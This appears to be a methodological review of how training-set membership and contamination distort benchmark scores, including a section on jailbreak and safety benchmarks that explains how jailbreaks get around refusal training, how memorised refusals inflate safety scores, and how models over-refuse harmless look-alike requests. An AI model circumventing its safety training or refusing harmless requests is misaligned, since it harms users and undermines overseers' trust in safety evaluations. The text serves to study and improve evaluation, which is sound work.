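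All twelve confidence intervals exclude zero. On average, almost the whole effect remained after paraphrasing and about 64% remained after restructuring. Accuracy on reworded tasks was therefore still higher for exposed tasks than for unexposed ones. In two of the four cases, accuracy also dropped more on exposed tasks, because accuracy on unexposed tasks was already at chance and had no room to fall.

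The results probably differ from those on WinoGrande because Singh's paraphrases and restructured tasks kept the key and its correct value, while the rewording in WinoGrande changes the words that determine the answer. A model could therefore answer Singh's tasks just by recognising the key. In one of the two training formats, it had learned the link between key and value without any programming task.

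The size of the effect depends on this set-up. The adapters saw each training record 32 times at the end of training, whereas a question on the web may appear once among trillions of words. The adapters could also beat chance on these tasks only by memory, while a model can often answer an ordinary exam question it hasn't seen, so exposure helps less there. Singh trained only one adapter per half, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

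### Rewording public questions

Most studies of public benchmarks can't control which questions a model saw in training, so they reword the questions and interpret a fall in accuracy as a sign of memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, March 2026) applied this method to 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version, which describes the key person or thing instead of naming it. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, a total drop of 7.0 points. The largest drops were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each.

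Each subject had only about 17 questions, so 19.8 points is roughly three questions per model. If GPT-4o made three law questions ambiguous or changed their correct answers, all six models would lose those points, so testing six models doesn't make up for having so few questions.

The figures are also inconsistent. The average drop is 11.5 points by subject but 7.0 by model. The indirect versions average 54.5% either way, but the originals average 66.0% by subject and 61.5% by model. If the subject figures and the other four models' results are right, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini averaged about 69% on the originals, but the figures by model are 58.8% and 52.9%. Their average drop would then be about 15 points, which matters because Reddy and Karmakar describe GPT-4o as robust to rewording.

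To connect the drops to exposure, they searched the web for a separate sample of MMLU questions, nine per subject, and found that 13.8% met their criteria for being online. But they excluded those questions from the rewording test, so they never measured exposure for any reworded question. They link the drop in law to exposure partly because a high share of accounting questions were online. An indirect version also requires an extra step of reasoning, which could lower accuracy even on a question no model had seen. Rewording new questions in the same way would show how much of the drop comes from this extra step.

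Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *LastingBench* that rewording can change scores in either direction. They rephrased questions about long documents without changing the meaning and tested nine models. On the 2WikiMQA benchmark, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, GPT-4o stayed at 72%, and Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. The average drop was about 3 points on 2WikiMQA and 5 points on another benchmark, HotpotQA. Memorisation might explain Qwen3-8B's fall, but Phi-4's rise needs explaining too, and the most likely explanation is that wording affects these models for many reasons.

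Fang and colleagues also tested for memorisation by removing the document and checking whether the model could still answer. GPT-4o and Phi-4 scored highest on 2WikiMQA without the document, at 35%, yet neither lost accuracy when the questions were rephrased. Qwen3-8B scored 27% and lost the most accuracy. At least one of the two tests must be measuring something other than exposure. The test without documents could easily be measuring general knowledge, as with BioASQ.

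### Safety tests and safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around that training, and safety benchmarks count how often such prompts succeed. A model may refuse a public test prompt because it has learned to recognise requests of that kind, or because its training data paired that exact prompt with a refusal, and both refusals count equally towards its score. If a model refuses 70% of new harmful prompts, but has trained on half of a benchmark and refuses every prompt in that half, it will refuse 85% of the benchmark overall.

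A memorised refusal may also survive rewording better than a memorised exam answer, because refusing remains correct however the harmful request is worded. A harmless request that looks harmful is the equivalent of a WinoGrande twin. A model that refuses anything resembling a harmful request will wrongly refuse it, so a high refusal rate is more informative when the model also answers such harmless requests.

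Researchers use public benchmarks for safety training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method whose jailbreak training data came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The paper reports results on two other benchmarks and checks whether models refuse harmless prompts too often. But any later model trained on the same data would have an advantage on HarmBench itself.

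In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests and tested them on 100 others. Jailbreaks succeeded on 32% to 38% of the test requests before training and on 0% to 1% afterwards. A model can evidently refuse a request it wasn't trained on. But the test requests also came from HarmBench, so the models may not do as well on requests from elsewhere.

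Checks for exact copies don't settle the question either. *HARC* (2026) reports no exact overlap between its training and test prompts, but one of its comparison training sets covers the same topics as the jailbreak tests.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides some evidence that the source of the safety data affects which harmful prompts succeed against a model. Changing the safety data used in fine-tuning altered the set of successful prompts more than repeating the training run did. Almost all of the extra change was on prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that also supplied some of the original training data. The experiment covered three base models and one alternative dataset, and the researchers decided to split the results by source only after seeing the data. It also did not measure whether exposure makes fewer prompts succeed.

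*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a much larger difference between public and new prompts. Young tested ten filters, models that screen requests before they reach a chatbot. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suggests that the filters had trained on the public prompts.

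However, the two sets aren't comparable, because 600 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A filter that let everything through would score 46% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 39 points, even if it had never seen any of the prompts. This imbalance can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's gap, because the model caught at least 83% of the harmful public prompts, even assuming it classified every harmless one correctly, and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

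A gap of at least 47 points therefore remains, but the new prompts were also of different kinds from the public ones and may have been harder. For another filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 points. Differences in exposure could explain this contrast, but so could differences in what the developers trained each filter to block.

### Public practice prompts and private test prompts

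One remedy is to keep the test prompts secret. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, divides the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its AILuminate safety benchmark into a public Practice set and a private Official set. Developers can prepare with the public prompts, but the official score is based on the private ones.

Its jailbreak benchmark applies this idea only in part so far. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, and submitted each one both directly and in several jailbreak versions. They measure the resilience gap, which is the share of safe responses to the direct requests minus the share under attack:

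$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}.$$

Here NVR is the rate of non-violating responses. Across eight models, unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The jailbreak versions are private, because developers could otherwise train on them and raise their scores without making their models more robust. But the 264 underlying requests come from the public Practice set.

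Training on those public requests could distort the gap. Suppose a model gives safe responses to 80% of the direct requests and 70% of the jailbreak versions, a gap of 10 points. If its developer trains it on the public requests, safe responses to the direct requests might rise to 95% while those to the jailbreak versions stay at 70%, widening the gap to 25 points. The model would then look less resilient, although it was as safe under attack as before. If the training also improved its responses to the jailbreak versions, the model would look safer under attack than it would be with new requests.

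Exposure to the style of an attack can also matter. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. Errors by the automated judges or a failure to understand the altered prompts could also explain the result.

MLCommons intends to take the underlying requests from the private Official set in future versions. Private prompts can still leak during testing, because submitting them to a company's hosted model gives them to that company. This is one reason the first version covers only models with downloadable weights, for which MLCommons can control who keeps the prompts.

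## How to control for membership in a robustness comparison

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of membership is to use every example once as a member and once as a non-member. In the invented crossover comparison below, model A trains on part A of the data, model B trains on part B, and the same attack is run against both models on both parts. The figures are robust accuracies.

| | Attacked on part A | Attacked on part B |
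|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on part A | 90% | 50% |
| Model B, trained on part B | 46% | 88% |

Attacking the models only on part A would put model A 44 points ahead, while attacking them only on part B would put model B 38 points ahead.

Suppose each score is the sum of three effects: how robust the model is in general, how easy the part is, and a fixed bonus for members. Model A's 44-point advantage on part A is then the bonus plus its real lead, and model B's 38-point advantage on part B is the bonus minus that lead. The ease of the parts cancels, because each subtraction uses only one part. This gives

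$$\text{membership gap} = \frac{(90-46)+(88-50)}{2} = 41, \qquad \text{model A's lead} = \frac{44-38}{2} = 3.$$

The crossover design comes from medicine, where each patient takes both treatments, half of them in one order and half in the other. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, describe its main danger as carryover, when the first treatment still affects the patient during the second. Models trained from scratch avoid this because model B was never trained on part A, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may not. If the pretraining data contained both parts, both models have already been trained on every example, and the measured gap between members and non-members will probably be too small.

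### Additivity and random assignment

The calculation assumes that the three effects add up and that the membership bonus is the same for both models. But the same four numbers would also result if both models were equally robust on new examples, with 46% on part A and 50% on part B, and training added 44 points for model A's members and 38 for model B's. The average gap would still be 41 points, but model A's 3-point lead would come entirely from its larger membership bonus.

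According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, medical crossover trials must similarly assume that the difference between treatments doesn't depend on the period in which patients take them. For robust accuracy, additivity must fail near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 70% on new examples can't gain another 41 points.

If examples are assigned to the two parts at random, the parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so the models' scores on the part they did not train on are directly comparable. Model A gets 50% and model B gets 46%, so A leads by about 4 points on new examples, regardless of their membership bonuses. For the models to be equally robust on new examples, part B would have to be 4 points easier than part A. With 25,000 images in each part, a difference of more than 0.9 points would occur by chance in only about one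 in 20 splits. If there are enough data, a third part that neither model trains on is better still, because both models can be tested on the same new examples.

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat membership as a treatment in a randomised trial. They define its average effect as

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1)-Y(0)\big],$$

where $Y(1)$ is the outcome for an example if the model trains on it and $Y(0)$ is the outcome if it doesn't. In their most rigorous design, a coin toss decides whether one example joins the training data, and a new model is trained for every toss. A cheaper design trains a single model on a random selection of the examples.

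The two-model design is subject to interference, which means that adding one example changes the model and so can change the outcome for others. The simplest case is near-copies. If one version of a photograph is in part A and another is in part B, the photograph isn't really new to either model. Assigning both versions to the same part avoids this. Even and colleagues prove that the difference in averages still approaches the true effect if training is stable, which roughly means that replacing one training example barely changes the loss on the others. Their proof covers outcomes based on the loss, so extending it to robust accuracy would require assuming the same stability under attack.

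Lee and colleagues attacked the same 5,000 images on two networks, one trained with them and one without. This was only half of a crossover, because the second network had no training images that the first lacked. Without the reverse comparison, they could not estimate a general difference between the networks.

Splitting the data in half leaves each model with 25,000 training images, which probably overstates the membership gap for a model trained on all 50,000, since gaps tend to grow as training sets shrink. An alternative is to divide the data randomly into tenths and train ten models, each with a different tenth left out. Each model then has 45,000 training images, and every example is a non-member for one model, but training takes about nine times as much computation as with two models.

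### How many examples are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of a score. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent examples right, the 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a robust accuracy near 50%, the intervals are:

| Examples | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 |
| 325 (all duplicates counted in the CIFAR-10 test set) | ±5.4 |
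| 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |

Only 286 of the 325 duplicates Barz and Denzler counted have their copy in the training set, which widens the interval to ±5.8 points. A sample that size is enough to detect a gap of 49 points, like the one in Song and colleagues' network, but not to tell whether one training method benefits from the copies a few points more than another.

A difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. With two separate groups of 1,000 examples, the interval on the difference is about ±4.4 points. Attacking both models on the same 1,000 examples can make it much narrower, because the examples on which they agree add nothing to the difference. If $b$ is the share that only model A gets right and $c$ the share that only model B gets right, the difference and its interval are

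$$(b-c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose only model A is correct on 65 of the 1,000 examples and only model B is correct on 35. Model A then leads by 3 percentage points, with an interval of ±2.0. If we ignored the pairing, the interval would be ±4.4, and we couldn't rule out that model B was better.

Miller recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. How much pairing reduces the variance depends on how strongly their results are correlated. Miller claims in a worked example that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.8 and the variance falls by four fifths.

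Pairing helps less with the membership gap. In the crossover table, the models' scores on part A differ by 44 points, so the models must disagree on at least 44% of its examples. With 1,000 examples, pairing narrows the interval on that difference from ±3.6 points to ±3.1 at best. Using 1,000 examples from each part gives a membership gap of 41 points and a lead of 3, each with an interval of at least ±2.2.

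Published results often leave out the pairing. Of the 83 medical crossover trials that Li, Yu and colleagues reviewed, 72% presented their data as if different patients had taken each treatment, and only 23% gave a measure of precision that accounted for the pairing. Similarly, if a robustness paper publishes only percentages, readers can't calculate how often two models disagreed. Publishing each model's result on every example solves this problem. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for language-model evaluations, calculates paired intervals from such results.

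### Examples that come in groups

The formulas above assume independent examples. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Jailbreak tests have the same problem when they include several versions of each harmful request. If ten versions of each of 100 requests always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval is ±9.8 points instead of ±3.1.

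*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also runs a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A membership study could run a similar check by attacking a third model that was trained on neither part of the data. If that model is clearly more robust on one part than the other, something other than membership is causing the difference.

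### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same network gives a slightly different score because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points in robust accuracy over five runs of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and 0.13 for its own method. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports 0.06 to 0.07 for its methods, but its three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

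With a standard deviation of 0.18 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has an interval of about ±0.5 points. If two networks disagree on 10% of 10,000 test images, the choice of images gives a further interval of about ±0.6 points. The squares of these errors add, so the combined interval is about ±0.8 points. The top two networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard shown in *RobustBench* scored 66.58% and 65.88%, a difference of 0.70 points. If the same assumptions held for them, their order would be uncertain even without any membership effect.

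Variation between training runs matters little for a membership gap of 40 points, but it does for a gap of one or two. The two models in a crossover also train on different images, so their results may vary more than those of repeated runs on the same data. Repeating the experiment with new random splits would measure the variation from both training and data. More runs can't make up for too few examples, because every run is evaluated on the same ones, which may be unrepresentative.

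### An attack that works equally well on both groups

Even a perfect random split gives the wrong answer if the attack fails more often on members. Suppose the true robust accuracy is 40% in both groups, so a perfect attack would succeed on the other 60%. If the attack misses a third of those cases among members and none among non-members, the measured robust accuracy is 60% for members and 40% for non-members, a 20-point gap caused entirely by the attack.

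This can happen because the usual attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to one minus that probability. The probability depends on the difference between the network's raw outputs for the two classes, called logits. If the correct class's logit is higher by 5, one minus the probability is 0.0067. If it is higher by 20, which is more likely for an image the network has trained on, one minus the probability is about two billionths.

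The standard attack with a per-pixel limit uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient isn't necessarily a problem. But the computer may round a very small gradient to exactly zero, which leaves the attack without a direction. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient entries were almost all zero. Dividing all its logits by a constant changed none of its predictions but made the same attack much more effective.

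One remedy is to attack the logit margin, which is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. Its gradient doesn't disappear when the probability approaches 1. The Carlini-Wagner loss does this, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide the lead by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

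Here $c$ is the logit of the correct class, $r$ is the logit of its closest rival, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The lead, $c - r$, has its sign reversed because the attack maximises the ratio. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. In a comparison of 43 models, one version of the usual attack gave an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and about 50.5% with either margin loss. An error of four points could easily be mistaken for a small membership gap if it affected mainly members.

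Changing the attack's loss isn't always enough. Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, show that one of the two logits in a margin loss can dominate the gradient and send the attack in a poor direction. They found this in 6 of 17 defences, and an attack that first worked on the two logits separately lowered the measured robustness of those defences by about another 2%. It is safer to run several different attacks and count an example as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four: one that uses cross-entropy, one that uses the DLR loss, one that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients.

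Adversarial training adds another difference between members and non-members, because only members were attacked during training. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to the particular attack used in training, so testing with that attack again could inflate the measured robustness of members most. However, *RobustBench* finds that robust networks tend to be underconfident, so vanishing gradients are less likely to explain a gap between members and non-members in those networks than in standard ones.

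Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that a membership study can run on each group separately:

- Doubling the number of attack steps shouldn't raise the success rate. If it does so only for members, the original attack was too short for them.
- Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing as the perturbation limit grows. An attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any image plain grey.
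- Attacks without gradients should rarely succeed where gradient attacks fail. If they often do so for members, the gradients are misleading.

They also recommend trying adversarial examples made on a similar model. A crossover already includes such a model. Model B was not trained on part A, so it is less likely to be overconfident on those examples, and perturbations that fool it can be tried on model A.

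### When retraining is impossible

Many researchers can't retrain the model they are testing, because training costs too much or the developer hasn't released the data. They can still reduce some of the errors in the comparison.

Deleting test examples that have a near-copy in the training data removes hidden members from the non-member group. However, copies that the search missed remain, and the deletions can change the mix of examples. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership inference on language models, describes a case where researchers removed overlapping GitHub files from a random set of non-members. So many files overlapped that those left were mostly outliers, and a simple classifier that looked only at which words each file contained could tell members from non-members with a score of 0.68, where chance is 0.5. It is fairer to filter both groups the same way by also dropping members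 that have copies elsewhere in the training data.

**Matching on difficulty.** If members are easier on average, we can give more weight to the non-members that resemble them. In this invented example, there are 1,000 examples in each group:

| | Members | Non-members | Robust accuracy, members | Robust accuracy, non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 500 | 95% | 60% |
| Hard | 200 | 500 | 80% | 10% |
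| All, unweighted | | | 92% | 35% |

The raw gap in robust accuracy between members and non-members is 57 points. Weighting each easy non-member by 1.6 and each hard one by 0.4 matches the members' mix of 80% easy and 20% hard. This raises the non-members' robust accuracy to 50% and reduces the gap to 42 points.

Even and colleagues use a general version of this method. They train a classifier to estimate the probability $\pi(x)$ that an example with given features is a member, and weight each non-member by $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$. In a test on CIFAR-10, 90% of the members were clean images and 10% noisy, while the non-members had the reverse mix. Guessing membership from the loss scored 0.72 without weighting and 0.63 with it, close to the 0.65 they obtained when both groups had the same mix.

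Weighting removes only differences that the features capture. It also becomes unreliable when some members have hardly any counterparts among the non-members, because a few examples then carry huge weights. The measure of difficulty needs care too. Lee and colleagues' ranking counts mistakes during training, so it doesn't exist for test images, and the tested model's own loss makes members look easy because it trained on them. A separate model that trained on neither group avoids both problems. (Keeping only the examples that the tested model classifies correctly isn't a substitute, since it leaves more hard examples among the members.)

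One way to control for membership is to use items written after training. A model can't have trained on a question that didn't exist yet, so new items remove direct exposure, as do private test prompts that stay private. But new items don't remove distribution shift. Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The loss separated members from non-members with a score above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, but about 0.6 when they were other Biden titles. Most of the apparent memorisation came from a difference in language between the two administrations.

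A simple check is whether a classifier can separate members from non-members without using the tested model. *FiMMIA* (2025) does this with basic features of the images or text, and found severe shifts between the two groups in most of the membership benchmarks it examined. The check isn't conclusive, because a classifier that fails on average may still separate outliers, as *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out. A classifier may also succeed by using differences in topic or date that don't affect how easy the examples are to attack.

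An older model that predates both sets of items can help estimate the difference in difficulty between them. If its robust accuracy is 8 points lower on the new items and the tested model's is 12 points lower, exposure might explain the remaining difference of about 4 points. This again assumes that the effects of difficulty and exposure are additive.

**Comparing checkpoints.** Some developers release copies of a language model saved at different stages of training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use them to compare how much the model improves on members and non-members:

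$$\text{effect} = (\text{members after} - \text{members before}) - (\text{non-members after} - \text{non-members before}).$$

The "before" score is robust accuracy just before the model trains on the members. If robust accuracy then rises from 40% to 70% on members and from 50% to 62% on non-members, the final scores differ by only 8 points, but the estimated effect is 30 − 12 = 18 points because the members started out harder. The method removes any constant difference in difficulty. The estimate will still be off if the two groups would have improved at different rates anyway, which is likely if one contains more of the hard examples that models learn late. The method is better suited to language models that train on their data once than to image networks that train on it 200 times.

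A paper can report the share of its test examples that are copies of training examples, along with the model's robust accuracy on the training set. These figures don't correct the score, but a reader can put them into the inflation formula to estimate the most that copies are likely to have added to it. Attacking 1,000 random training images takes little compute and gives robust accuracy on the training set to within about three points. The gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets can reflect other differences between the two sets as well as membership.

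### What published guidance covers

Carlini and colleagues' guidance is mostly about whether the attack was strong enough. Their checklist covers the attacker's goals and knowledge, clean accuracy, the choice of attacks and whether the attacks converged. It has no item on near-duplicates, training-set membership or error bars. Their closest advice is a warning that a proof of robustness for specific examples does not apply to other examples. They also recommend recording, for each example, whether any of the attacks succeeded, which is the data a paired analysis needs.

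*RobustBench* runs the same attacks on every network and flags results that may be unreliable. Its leaderboard marks networks trained on extra data, because such data give a clear advantage, but the mark doesn't show whether any of the training data overlap with the test set. The leaderboard gives no uncertainty intervals.

Miller's recommendations cover standard errors, grouped questions, repeated answers, paired differences and the number of questions needed, but not whether the model has trained on the questions. The formulas treat the questions as a random sample from a larger population. If the model has trained on some of them, a larger sample narrows the interval but leaves the score inflated. On CIFAR-10, for example, near-copies of training images could raise robust accuracy by up to about 1.4 points, more than the ±1.0 margin on that figure.

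Most guidance on membership comes from privacy research. *SoK* recommends splitting examples randomly into members and non-members, and *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that non-members collected afterwards are likely to differ from the members in other ways. Both papers study whether someone can detect that a model trained on an example. To study robustness, researchers would keep the random split but measure whether an attacker can change the model's answer.
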